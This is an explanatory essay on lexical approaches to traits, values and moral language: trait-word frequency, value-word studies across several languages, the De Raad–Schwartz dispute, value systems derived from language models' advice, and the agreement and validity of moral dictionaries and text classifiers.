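*An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability ratings* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) reports ratings of 500 adjectives by 822 people in the United States and compares them with word frequencies from two databases, one built from film and television subtitles. Words for more desirable traits were more frequent, but the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.22. Words for traits that are easy to observe, such as being loud or talkative, were also more frequent, with correlations of 0.22 and, in the subtitles, 0.30. Word length had the strongest correlations with frequency, at −0.32 and −0.46, with shorter words being more frequent. Length is probably more an effect of frequency than a cause, since speakers tend to shorten the words they use most.

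These figures don't directly test the prediction about importance, because a very undesirable trait can be very important. "Cruel" scores low on desirability, but people care a great deal about whether someone is cruel. If importance is high at both ends of the desirability scale while frequency rises mainly towards the positive end, frequency will be a poor measure of importance.

The positive lean may be partly because there are more good people to describe. Leising and colleagues found that raters thought the more frequent terms applied to more people. Dustin Wood found a correlation of 0.25 between desirability and frequency, and suggested that social pressure makes valued traits more common. On this account, people often say "kind" because many people around them have learned to be kind, and they would have occasion to say it even if they cared no more about kindness than punctuality.

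The number of synonyms for a trait also doesn't match how often people use them. Roivainen searched the internet for phrases such as "because he is a kind person", reasoning that a trait word in such a phrase is used to explain something. He also counted phrases such as "very kind person" in books, and added up the results for each of Goldberg's groups of near-synonyms.

| Group of near-synonyms | Number of words | Online phrases with "because" | Phrases with "very" in books, per billion |
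|---|---|---|---|
| Morality ("ethical", "honest", "moral", "principled") | 4 | 115 | 7.2 |
| Intelligence ("intelligent", "bright", "smart") | 3 | 81 | 14.4 |
| Rudeness ("rude", "impolite", "scornful" and others) | 6 | 32 | 0.7 |
| Cooperation ("helpful", "patient", "reasonable" and others) | 7 | 30 | 6.5 |

Rudeness has twice as many words as intelligence, but the books use the intelligence words about 20 times as often. The groups come from one of Goldberg's trimmed lists, so they omit some English words, such as "clever" and "brainy" from the intelligence group. Anyone who counts synonyms has to make cuts like these or include many words that people rarely use. Condon and McDougald note that one long list includes "unmaidenly" and "unmercenary", while large studies have left out everyday words such as "nerdy".

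Roivainen also found that how often a word is used correlated only weakly with its highest loading on a Big Five factor (0.19 for the online phrases and 0.06 for the books). "Humble" and "moral", like "honest", are common words that fit poorly into the five factors. So a researcher would get three different rankings of traits by measuring importance through number of synonyms, frequency of use or factor loadings.

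### More words for vices, more use for virtues

Of the 876 German descriptors, 56.3 per cent were negative, and the negative ones were more extreme. Yet only four of the 15 descriptors that participants gave most often were negative ("egotistical", "arrogant", "dishonest" and "pretentious"). The task favoured praise, since 64 per cent of the descriptions concerned the participants themselves or people they liked. That weakens the evidence that people use positive words more, but it makes the majority of negative words more surprising. Raters also judged positive words to be broader and to apply to more people. People can describe many acquaintances with one word like "nice", but they tend to be more specific about what is wrong with someone.

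Whether English has more positive or negative trait words depends on the kind of trait. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* (2025) analyzes 2,847 trait words that were compiled using language models and rated by 3,070 English speakers on 24 dimensions. The dimensions reduced to four factors: fitness, which includes attractiveness; agency, which includes assertiveness; communion, which includes morality and friendliness; and traditionalism. Communion has more negative words than positive ones, while agency and traditionalism have more positive ones.

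The researchers tentatively suggest that people use trait words to predict how others will behave. Because cooperation is common and skill is rare in most fields, it is more informative to report that someone is uncooperative or skilled than to report the opposite. This fits Austin's observation that speakers leave the normal case unmarked, and it would mean that words for communal traits accumulate where people need to warn one another or assign blame.

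Grammar may add to the number of negative words. English can turn a word of praise into a criticism with a prefix, as in "unkind", "dishonest" and "impolite", and fewer prefixed words, such as "unselfish", turn a criticism into praise. But English forms "incompetent" and "unintelligent" just as easily, so prefixes don't explain why agency has more positive words.

If the warning explanation is right, a long list of words for treachery is evidence that people care about loyalty. Similarly, a word count meant to gauge the importance of honesty would have to include "deceitful", "underhanded" and "unscrupulous" as well as "truthful" and "sincere". Even then, the total would partly reflect how many ways there are to be dishonest and how often people have encountered them.

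### What the counts are worth

The correlations are easier to judge when turned into a guess. Take two trait words at random and guess that the more frequent one names the more desirable quality. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, then

chance of guessing correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = 0.24, the more used of two trait words has about a 58 per cent chance of naming the quality speakers admire more, compared with 50 per cent for a guess made without knowing which word they use more. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. These figures are approximate because desirability ratings bunch towards both ends of the scale. Dustin Wood's result gives no reason to put the ratio above 1 for synonyms.

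How strongly a word praises or condemns is a better clue to importance. With the correlation of 0.55 from the newer German study, the same formula gives a 69 per cent chance of picking the more important of two traits, and a ratio of about 2.2. Researchers can measure this strength by asking people, as Britz and colleagues did. Their raters put "trustworthy", "hardworking" and "helpful" at the top for social desirability and "racist" and "violent" at the bottom. Some participants rated what society finds desirable and others what they personally found positive, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99. Only eight of the 500 words were positive on one scale and negative on the other, including "eccentric" and "introverted", which got mildly positive personal ratings but negative ratings for social desirability. Such ratings are self-reports, and agreement about a word like "cruel" is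 partly agreement about its meaning, but the ratings are better evidence of what speakers admire than how often they use the words.

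## Value systems built from lists of value words

Psychologists also used word lists to study goals instead of traits, but they asked a different question. Instead of saying how well "generous" describes someone, participants say how far "generosity", "success" or "faith" is a guiding principle in their lives. The philosopher William Alston showed why the two questions can get different answers. Calling a man very cooperative contradicts saying that he rarely complies with reasonable requests, but he could have a strong need for close relationships and rarely do anything to foster them. Alston thought values were like needs in this way.

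*From Affect to Values*, a 2025 paper on the lexical approach, notes that lexical studies often start by counting words. Studies of value words instead take their items from the dictionary and ask participants to rate how important each one is. If a language had twelve words for wealth and one for mercy, a participant could still give mercy the top score and rate all twelve wealth words low.

The average rating of a word shows how important people say it is, while the correlations between ratings show which values go together. If every participant raised their rating of honesty by one point, its average would rise but its correlations would stay the same. So a factor called benevolence shows that people who rate kindness highly also tend to rate generosity highly, but not that people consider benevolence important.

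### Estonian, German, Dutch and Spanish

Aavik and Allik were the first to apply the method to values, in Estonia in 2002. They selected 560 value-related words from a dictionary of standard Estonian, cut the list to 78, and asked 294 participants to rate the words as guiding principles. They analyzed the ratings with principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. It combines the ratings into a few weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variation as possible. They found six components: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. These overlapped only partly with the values in Schwartz's survey. Scores on the survey could hardly predict some of the components, so Aavik and Allik concluded that it did not fully represent Estonian values.

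The six components also correlated with one another and loaded on a single broader dimension. Researchers in Spain found something similar. Before they separated the components, the first accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in ratings of 566 words, as it would if every pair of words correlated at about 0.17. A person who rates nearly everything highly may care about many things or may just tend to use the top of the scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

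| Language | Words rated | Participants | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78 | 294 | Six, listed above |
| German (Austria) | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 | Five from the nouns, four from the adjectives |
| Dutch | 641 | 634 | Eight, including benevolence, competence, spirituality, and status and comfort |
| Spanish | 566 | 532 | Seven: social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, equilibrium, family and idealism |

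The Austrian study tested an older distinction between terminal values, which are states a person wants to reach, and instrumental values, which are ways of behaving. It used a list of nouns for the first kind and a list of adjectives for the second. All four adjective components matched components from the nouns, which suggests that people don't separate goals from ways of behaving when they think about their values. A later study in Northern Sotho, a South African language without adjectives, used 138 nouns and found five components.

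As in trait research, a few judges decided which words participants would see. The Dutch researchers began with 4,659 words. The Spanish team began with a database of 31,428 common words, which one researcher cut to 2,356. A panel of three judges and then a panel of eight reduced the list to 650, and two judges removed synonyms to reach 566.

That first researcher also removed words with negative connotations, because a value is something people want. Participants given such a list can say that loyalty guides them, but the list leaves out words of blame such as "treachery" and "cruelty", which are some of the better evidence of what speakers care about.

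The Spanish participants were all university students, and more than four in five studied psychology or teaching. Some of the components were also unstable. When the researchers split the words at random into two sets and compared the results, the social recognition components agreed almost perfectly, with a congruence of 0.95, but congruence was only 0.70 for family and 0.67 for idealism. The sizes of the components did not clearly indicate how many to keep, and the team chose seven partly because it could not interpret some components in larger solutions.

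### What survives a comparison between languages

To compare languages, researchers need words that appear on all the lists. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* matched 641 Dutch descriptors with 496 German ones and found 168 in common. The researchers compared the German and Dutch components in three ways and arrived at a joint structure of five components.

In 2016 De Raad and colleagues extended the comparison to the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They used the same 139 items in each country to measure five components: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. These items made up less than a quarter of either the Dutch or the Spanish list, and they left out most of the words that might have revealed something peculiar to one country. Finding such differences had been the main reason for starting from each country's own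 dictionary. De Raad's team also ran a broader analysis to keep more of the local content, and that analysis became the main subject of the dispute with Schwartz.

### Officially promoted values in China

A 2023 Chinese study shows how much the source of a word list can matter. The researchers first asked an open question, "What is most important to you personally?", and got usable answers from 952 people. Family affection came first with 332 mentions, followed by health with 268. Money, happiness and friendship were next, with 95 to 99 each.

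The researchers then read the four volumes of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China* and extracted 417 expressions of value, counting each only once. Harmony ranked first, followed by striving and inclusiveness. In the open survey, only seven people had mentioned harmony, and nobody had mentioned "win-win", which was also prominent in the books.

Finally, the researchers combined both sets of words with others from existing questionnaires, cut the combined list to 76, and asked 1,814 people to choose the five they valued most. Health came first. Patriotism rose to second place from tenth in the open survey, while friendship fell from fifth to 45th. Harmony came 35th. They then grouped the 33 most popular words, based on how often people chose them together, into four clusters: self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, interpersonal ethics and social development.

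They interpret the popularity of patriotism and honesty as a sign that people have internalised values the government promotes. That may be right, and honesty was also popular in the open survey. But a printed list also reminds people of the approved answers, and a participant may tick "patriotic" because it seems like what a decent citizen should choose. The two surveys used different people and different tasks, so they can't separate these explanations. They do show that a word list influences which values people report, since only 73 people in the larger sample chose friendship, while 95 had volunteered it in a sample about half the size.

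### The dispute of 2017

De Raad and colleagues presented their method as a remedy for the flaws in Schwartz's. They argued that a theorist who decides in advance which values exist may give some too much space and leave others out. They thought Schwartz's system overrepresented security and underrepresented aesthetic values. Schwartz replied in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017) that they had mistaken the purpose of his theory, which was never meant to catalogue value terms. He argued that any value found in a dictionary will have a place on his circle, even if no questionnaire includes it.

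On aesthetics, the word lists mostly support Schwartz. He reports that researchers in 20 countries could add missing values to his survey before using it, and none proposed an aesthetic one. In the three-country data, the word "aesthetics" grouped with comfort, consumption and sexuality under status and prestige. The Spanish students' ratings put beauty and elegance with fame and success. The only exception Schwartz could find was a Dutch component that was partly about aesthetics.

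The absence of security is harder to explain. None of the labels in the three-country analysis mentioned it, and the one word that referred to it directly was the 43rd item under competence and self-realization. Schwartz considers this a problem for the word lists, because security becomes people's main concern when they feel even moderately threatened. The absence is probably a result of the method. In the Spanish data, the seventh component had a size of 8.2. By the formula for factor size, a separate group of words that correlate at 0.5 would need 16 members to match it. If a language has only three or four words for security, participants could give all of them the highest rating without producing a security component. The number of words therefore does affect the result, because it influences which values appear as components.

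The broader claim that Schwartz's circle already covers whatever the lists find is difficult to test, because any word has some position on a two-dimensional map and so no new word could refute it. The order of the values around the circle can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. When De Raad's team extracted seven components, six resembled Schwartz's power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation, and those that had split from the same parent component were neighbours on his circle, or nearly so. Schwartz also cites a 2016 analysis that found his circle in data from an Estonian questionnaire, which was built from value words without reference to his theory.

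In the Spanish circle, by contrast, achievement, power and stimulation fell almost together on one side, while universalism and security fell together on the other, although Schwartz's order puts other values between them. Tradition and conformity fitted the map worst. Schwartz suggests that such differences may come from methods or the choice of items, or that values lie on a sphere, which would look different from different angles. A sphere could explain the mismatch, but it would allow more arrangements than a circle, so the theory would rule out less.

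Schwartz also compared how the three countries ranked on De Raad's components with how they ranked on established measures of national culture. Virtue and pleasure each matched one measure perfectly, which he took as support for those two components. But three countries can only be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in six. He made eight comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two perfect matches.

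In their reply, De Raad and colleagues argued that a list derived from theory can miss values and the structure among them. The Spanish results partly support this. Family and idealism (which includes ecology, political activism and nationalism) had only low to moderate correlations with any of Schwartz's values. The Spanish team judged that even all his values together did not fully cover equilibrium, which combines calm with good sense. These components add to Schwartz's list, but family and idealism were also the least stable of the seven.

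The Spanish team also reported that its seven components predicted the values in the other systems well, with multiple correlations from 0.76 to 0.95. Some agreement was guaranteed, however, because the same participants' ratings of the same words were used on both sides of the comparison. The researchers had represented the other systems with matching words from their own list of 566, including 88 for Schwartz's values.

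Starting from a dictionary can miss values too. The Dutch researchers found no direct synonym among their 641 words for 25 of the words in Schwartz's survey, so they had to add those words for the comparison. On the evidence so far, Schwartz is mostly right that word lists have turned up few values that his theory doesn't cover, while De Raad has good reason to doubt that the values of every language fall into the same order. Schwartz's remaining challenge to lexical researchers was to show that their components keep what is specific to a culture and predict attitudes and behaviour better than existing scales do. Without such a test, there is little reason to prefer the lexical components for explaining what people do.

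### The same method with language models

Researchers have since used the method to look for values in large language models. An early attempt was ValueLex, which Biedma and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked a set of models directly about their values and collected 745 distinct ones. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that direct questions invite biased answers, that the correlations in ValueLex lack a theoretical basis, and that nobody had tested the resulting system for reliability or usefulness. Their own method replaces both the dictionary and the questionnaire, and runs in five steps:

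1. A model breaks text written by language models into short statements that express a value. The text comes from four earlier collections, including ValueLex, which contributes its list of values directly.
2. Another model names the values behind each statement. Together the collections yield 127,407 labels, 1,183 of them distinct.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent label of each pair, which leaves 123 values.
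4. Language models answer 123 requests for advice, one written for each value, and an evaluator model scores the answers on all 123 values.
5. Principal component analysis groups the values by how their scores correlate.

In the third step, the researchers treat frequency as a sign of priority, which is a doubtful inference for trait words. It does little harm here because it only determines which of two similar labels they keep. The fourth step departs further from the human studies because the models don't rate any words. Instead, they are asked for advice, such as whether someone should make great sacrifices to help others, and the evaluator infers the values from the answers. The evaluator's judgments match those of psychologists about 90 per cent of the time.

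Ye and colleagues report five factors. Social responsibility includes equity, empathy and teamwork. Risk-taking includes challenge, boldness and adventure, with stability at the opposite end. Rule-following includes order, responsibility and prudence. Self-competence includes confidence and achievement, and rationality includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence. Risk-taking correlates negatively with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality.

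All five pass the usual threshold of 0.7 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a scale agree. Social responsibility scores 0.957 and rationality 0.722, but the gap mostly reflects the number of items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, and roughly equal variation,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Rationality has four values, so its alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between them. Social responsibility has a much higher alpha, but because it has at least 40 values, the implied average is no more than about 0.36.

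### How the model factors compare with Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues tested their system against Schwartz's in three ways. They first checked how well each grouping of the values reproduced the pattern in the scores. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, their five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On another measure of fit, where lower is better, their system did slightly worse, scoring 0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11 for Schwartz's two groupings. Researchers usually want at least 0.90 on the first measure and no more than about 0.08 on the second, so none of the three fits well. The comparison also favoured the new system, because its factors came from half of the same data, whereas software assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, and nobody gave the models a questionnaire designed for his theory.

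The second test used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions based on the new factors were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Schwartz's four groups and 74 per cent for his ten values, though the reported margins of 9 to 16 points either way overlap. In the third test, the researchers trained a model towards a target set of values under each system. Training with the new factors produced a better harmlessness score than training with Schwartz's ten values (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same helpfulness score (2.16 against 2.13).

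They also argue that their list of 123 values covers more than Schwartz's ten. In a sample of 512 real conversations with models, every conversation involved at least six of the 123, while Schwartz's ten covered 93 per cent of the conversations. A list twelve times as long should cover more, and the average conversation matched 47.6 of the 123 values, which suggests that the evaluator finds values rather easily.

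### What a factor means when the raters are models

Ye and colleagues' 693 "subjects" were 33 models, each answering under 21 different instructions, whereas the participants in a human study are separate people with separate upbringings. Seven of the models came from one family, Qwen1.5, and the newest dated from 2024.

Of the 21 instructions, one told the model only to be a helpful assistant, one asked it to care about animal welfare, and 19 corresponded to Schwartz's 19 narrower values. For example, a model might have to answer as an assistant that wants an exciting life, or as one that wants to obey all rules and laws. Even if all 33 models had been identical, the instructions would have made the answers vary, and the analysis would still have found components. An instruction to seek excitement should raise the scores for adventure and boldness and lower the score for stability, a pattern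 that roughly matches the risk-taking factor.

The factors may therefore reflect which values models express together when they are told which values to hold, as much as lasting differences between models. They may also partly reflect the evaluator. If the evaluator can hardly distinguish equity from equality in a piece of advice, its scores for the two will correlate regardless of the models' values. Human raters can confuse similar words too, but each does so separately, whereas a single evaluator's tendencies affect all 693 sets of scores.

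Ye and colleagues do have some evidence that the models' value profiles are stable. They measured the models' values with two very different sets of prompts, one designed to reveal values and the other to provoke unsafe answers, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average. The scores are therefore less likely to depend on one set of questions, although both profiles came from the same kind of evaluation. A closer parallel to the human studies would need more than one evaluator and many models trained independently, without instructions about what to value. Even then, the factors would describe the values in the models' advice, which may differ from the values the models act on.

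## How moral words are counted, and what the counts predict

Studies that ask people to rate words only reach those willing to answer. For politicians, people who died a century ago or millions of social media users, researchers usually have only texts. The most common way to look for values in these texts is to count the words that appear in a moral dictionary. Most of these dictionaries follow moral foundations theory and list virtue words and vice words separately for each foundation.

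### Scoring a sentence by hand

Graham and Haidt, who created the first of these dictionaries, describe its output on their page *Other Materials* as the proportions of virtue and vice words for each foundation. The calculation is simple:

score = words in the text that are on the category's list / all words in the text

Suppose a small dictionary lists "fair", "just" and "equal" as fairness virtues and "unfair", "cheat" and "cheated" as fairness vices. The sentence "In fair weather the owner called the deal 'fair', but it was not fair to the crew he had cheated" has 20 words. "Fair" appears three times and "cheated" once, so the sentence scores 3/20, or 0.15, for virtues and 1/20, or 0.05, for vices, even though it describes an owner who cheated his crew.

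Each "fair" causes a different error. The first describes the weather. The second is the owner's word, which the writer quotes to reject it. The third follows "not". Many researchers also delete common words such as "the" and "was" before they count, and the usual lists of such words include "not". Deleting the listed words here would leave nine words, raise the virtue score to 0.33 and remove the only sign that the third "fair" is a criticism.

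If the researcher counts all fairness words together, without separating virtue from vice, the score is 4/20, and the only error is counting a word that refers to the weather. Negation and quotation can reverse a writer's attitude to a subject, but the sentence is still about that subject. A count is therefore better at showing that a text discusses fairness than at showing which side the writer takes.

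In a weighted dictionary, each word has a number between 0 and 1 for each foundation, and a text's score is the mean weight of its words that are in the dictionary. If the fairness weights were 0.3 for "fair", 0.4 for "cheated" and 0.1 for "deal", a sentence with three uses of "fair", one each of "cheated" and "deal", and no other dictionary words would score (3 × 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1)/5, or 0.28. Words outside the dictionary don't affect the mean, so the score shows what kind of moral words a text contains but reveals little about how many there are. A thousand-word report whose only dictionary word was a single "fair" would score 0.3.

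### Four moral dictionaries

Graham, Haidt and Nosek introduced the original Moral Foundations Dictionary in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). They chose the words from thesauruses and in discussions among themselves, and tried the dictionary on sermons from progressive and conservative American churches. It contains 295 words, according to Stecker and Hopp's *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (2025). The four studies in the 2009 paper found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

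Version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary has 2,103 words. Its creators chose new core words for each foundation and used software to find others that occur in similar contexts. To test the dictionary, they asked people online to write essays about particular foundations and checked how it scored them.

The extended dictionary, with about 3,200 words, draws on the judgments of online workers instead of experts. The workers read news articles, mostly about politics, and each highlighted the passages that seemed to express one assigned foundation. A word's weight is the share of its appearances that fell inside a highlight. If workers looking for care saw "wound" 50 times and highlighted it 20 times, its weight for care would be 0.4. The weights therefore reflect ordinary readers' reactions, but a neutral word can get a high weight because it often appears in moral passages.

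A fourth dictionary comes from a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which uses game theory to identify the problems of cooperation that moral rules solve, such as how to treat family or one's group. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues, also used crowd highlighting. The dictionary outperformed earlier ones in most of ten tests on texts that included news, journal entries, presidential speeches and films. These results are a good reason to try it, but they don't settle which theory is right, because a dictionary can predict better just by having a more useful set of words.

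The word lists based on moral foundations theory overlap surprisingly little. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that 281 of the nearly 600 words they counted in the original dictionary also appear in version 2.0. These shared words make up 47.5 per cent of the original and 13.8 per cent of version 2.0. In the extended dictionary, 89.5 per cent of the words appear in neither of the other two.

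They also found smaller faults in version 2.0. It lists "deify" but not "deified", and it counts "bully" even when it is an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent". It assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so a post about someone's mother gets a higher care score whatever she did. In one 140-word post, a single "refuse" was enough to produce an authority score.

Longer texts also contain more matches. In a set of Reddit posts, the number of matches correlated with post length at 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extended one. Dividing by length removes this effect. But a correlation of 0.98 means that the extended dictionary matches nearly the same share of words in every post, so researchers learn almost nothing from the number of matches and have to get any useful information from the weights.

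### Replacing counts with vectors and classifiers

Newer tools don't need an exact match. Many represent each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which software learns from the other words that tend to appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

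cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In distributed dictionary representation (DDR), a researcher averages the vectors of a few words typical of a moral foundation, then does the same for all the words in a text. The text's score is the cosine between the two averages. A sentence about sitting up all night with a sick child can then score highly for care without containing any word on a list. But opposites often occur in the same contexts, as "fair" and "unfair" do in sentences about wages, referees and trials. Their vectors are therefore similar, and the method has trouble separating praise from blame.

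Contextualized construct representation (CCR) turns a whole sentence into one vector and scores it by comparing that vector with the vectors of sentences from a psychological questionnaire that researchers have already tested on people. This takes some account of word order and context.

Researchers build a trained classifier by having people label thousands of texts with the moral foundations they contain, then training a language model to reproduce the labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained their classifier, Mformer, on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. On a standard measure of classification accuracy, it beat existing methods by 4 to 12 per cent on the same kinds of text and by up to 17 per cent on four other collections. They scored only whether a foundation was relevant to a text, without separating virtue from vice.

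A tweet or Reddit comment counted as an example of a moral foundation if even one annotator had marked it as one. A high score from a classifier trained on these labels therefore means that some readers would probably see moral content in the text. Its author may have been joking or reporting somebody else's opinion.

### Six tools on the same manifestos

If all these tools measure the moral foundations, they should rank the same texts in roughly the same order. Stecker and Hopp tested this on 810 election manifestos in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, from 324 parties in 29 countries. They scored an English version of each of the 961,455 sentences with six tools and averaged the scores for each manifesto.

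They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For any two manifestos, two tools agree if they give the higher score to the same one. Tau is the proportion of pairs on which the tools agree minus the proportion on which they disagree. Leaving ties aside,

chance that two tools agree on a pair = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0 means that two tools agree half the time, as they would by chance. Averaged over the foundations, tau was close to zero for most pairs of tools. The clear exception was the original dictionary and version 2.0, which share many words. CCR agreed slightly with the extended dictionary and with MoralBERT, a classifier trained on social media posts. The extended dictionary showed no relationship to the two older ones, although all three rely on word lists. Hopp had helped to create the extended dictionary, so the criticism was not limited to rivals' work.

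The lack of agreement limits how accurate the tools can be. Suppose two tools each correlate at 0.6 with the true moral content of the manifestos, and their errors are unrelated. Their scores should then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.23. If the correlation is near zero, at least one tool is measuring almost none of that content, unless their errors are negatively correlated.

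Another possibility is that the tools measure different things under the same name. One may detect explicit moral vocabulary, and another may detect subjects that people tend to moralise. In that case, each tool could measure its own target accurately, but researchers could not use a finding from one to predict what they would find with another.

The tools also differ in how well they separate the foundations. For each tool, Stecker and Hopp calculated the correlations between its scores for the different foundations.

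| Tool | How it scores a text | Correlations between its scores for different foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | Share of words on its lists | Almost none |
| Version 2.0 | Share of words on its longer lists | Almost none |
| Extended dictionary | Mean weight of the words it contains | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, negative between virtues and vices |
| DDR | Similarity to a few typical words | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
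| CCR | Similarity to questionnaire items and descriptions of moral violations | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | Classifiers trained on labelled posts | −0.5 to 0.5 |

With DDR, a manifesto that scores highly for care usually scores highly for authority and sanctity too, so the method hardly distinguishes the foundations. With the two older dictionaries, the correlations between foundations are low, but most sentences contain none of the dictionaries' words and score zero. The low correlations may therefore be due as much to missing data as to a clean separation between the foundations.

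Stecker and Hopp compared the tools with one outside standard, the judgments of human coders who had already marked the passages in the manifestos that deal with traditional morality. CCR matched those judgments far better than any other tool. This is the best evidence in the study that any of the tools works, though it concerns only one category.

The researchers also compared scores across languages, using a translated tool on each manifesto in its original language and the English tool on its English translation. For CCR, tau was mostly around 0.6, which means the two sets of scores ranked about 80 per cent of pairs of manifestos in the same order. For the original dictionary, tau ranged from 0 to a little above 0.5, and the German version did especially badly on authority and sanctity. Poor translation of the manifestos may explain some of the disagreement, but CCR used the same translations,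 so much of the difference between the two methods must come from the tools.

Manifestos are formal documents, and the tools' scores might match more closely on texts like those their creators used. On news articles, scores from the extended dictionary and version 2.0 had correlated between 0.16 and 0.62 for matching categories. These correlations are higher than those for the manifestos but still low for two measures of the same thing.

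### Do left and right use different moral words?

Different tools can also give different answers to larger questions. The oldest question in this field is whether people on the political left and right use different moral words, as the 2009 study concluded. In 2020 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer published two replications and six extensions of that study's text analysis. Wang and Inbar report in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* that the results were inconsistent and depended on the dictionary. They note that when the words on a list are uncommon, a count can change a great deal depending on exactly which words are included.

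Stecker and Hopp repeated a 2022 European study of whether a party's position on a cultural scale predicts the moral language in its manifesto. The scale runs from green and libertarian to traditionalist and nationalist. They had expert ratings of the parties' positions for 92 manifestos and controlled for the year and whether the party was in government.

The measured relationship between party ideology and moral language depended on the tool. More traditionalist parties used less fairness language according to the original dictionary and version 2.0, but more according to CCR. The extended dictionary and DDR mostly found no relationship.

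Some of the variation is probably due to chance. Six tools each produced a virtue and a vice score for five foundations, which makes 60 possible tests, although some of the statistical models failed. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 60 tests would be significant even if ideology had no effect, so a single significant result is weak evidence. The conflicting results for fairness are harder to attribute to chance, because they were significant in opposite directions.

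Stecker and Hopp were puzzled that, with the original dictionary, the virtues and vices of fairness had effects in the same direction, as did those of loyalty. We should expect this if word counts mainly reflect what a text is about. A party that campaigns on fairness will use "justice" and "discrimination" in the same paragraph, and a party that campaigns on something else will seldom use either word.

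Even a perfect tool for counting moral words would not show why politicians use them. Wang and Inbar used a vector method to analyse 687,360 tweets by members of the US Congress and 2,630,688 speeches from the House and Senate between 1981 and 2017. Both parties tended to use more moral language when they had less power. On Twitter, Democrats used more after Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. Their values probably did not change so quickly, but they had a new reason to condemn the government. A party with unchanged values could easily start using more moral words, so the rise is weak evidence of a change in values.

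### Posts and life stories compared with questionnaires

A more direct test compares people's texts with their own answers to a questionnaire. In *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) did this by using a dictionary to count moral words in the Facebook posts of 2,688 people. People who used more virtue words reported more concern with care and purity (another name for sanctity), and people who used more vice words reported less concern with authority. So the word counts were related to the writers' reported concerns, but only for some of the five foundations.

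The team published fuller results in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), which used 107,798 posts from 2,691 people, or about 40 each. They used several language-processing methods and tested the resulting models on people whose data they had not used to fit them. The language explained between 4 per cent (for fairness) and 21 per cent (for purity) of the variation in people's scores.

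These figures correspond to correlations between predicted and actual scores of 0.20 for fairness and 0.46 for purity. By the formula used earlier for pairs of trait words, someone who saw the predictions for two people would correctly pick the one more concerned with purity about 65 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. For fairness, the values are about 56 per cent and 1.3.

Fairness was the hardest concern to predict, even though *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* found that it was the most common concern in Facebook posts with moral language. Only 2.2 per cent of posts contained such language, so 40 posts would include fewer than one on average, which leaves few moral words for a dictionary to count. The predictions probably relied on other clues, since each concern also went with its own patterns of social and emotional language. For example, someone who cares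 about purity may mention church or prayer without making a moral judgment. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* reports a link between appraisal of fairness and language use among Japanese Twitter users, so the concerns that show up in what people write may depend on the language or the platform.

Life stories should be a better source, because people writing about the central events of their lives have good reason to mention what matters to them. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) tested this on students in New Zealand in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*. They counted value words in the students' stories, using a dictionary of 1,068 words for Schwartz's ten values, and compared the counts with the students' answers to a 57-item questionnaire.

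| What participants wrote | Participants | Average length in words | Average number of dictionary words | Average correlation with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, about a positive experience and a great challenge | 106 | 490 | 31 | 0.07 |
| Seven memories central to their lives | 152 | 1,999 | 92 | 0.12 |
| Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 150 | 304 | 16 | 0.01 |

The longest texts gave the best results, but four times as much writing raised the average correlation between the word count for a value and people's ratings of that value only from 0.07 to 0.12. The highest correlations in the second study were 0.25, for universalism and stimulation. In the picture stories, five of the ten correlations were negative. The count for one value often correlated as strongly with people's ratings of other values as with their ratings of the same one.

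Earlier tests of the same dictionary had similar results. Fischer and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.07 for Facebook updates and 0.16 for essays in which people had to describe their values. The second figure is strikingly low, given that those writers were addressing the same question as the questionnaire. Errors in the questionnaire explain only a little of why the correlations are so low, since most of its scales were fairly reliable.

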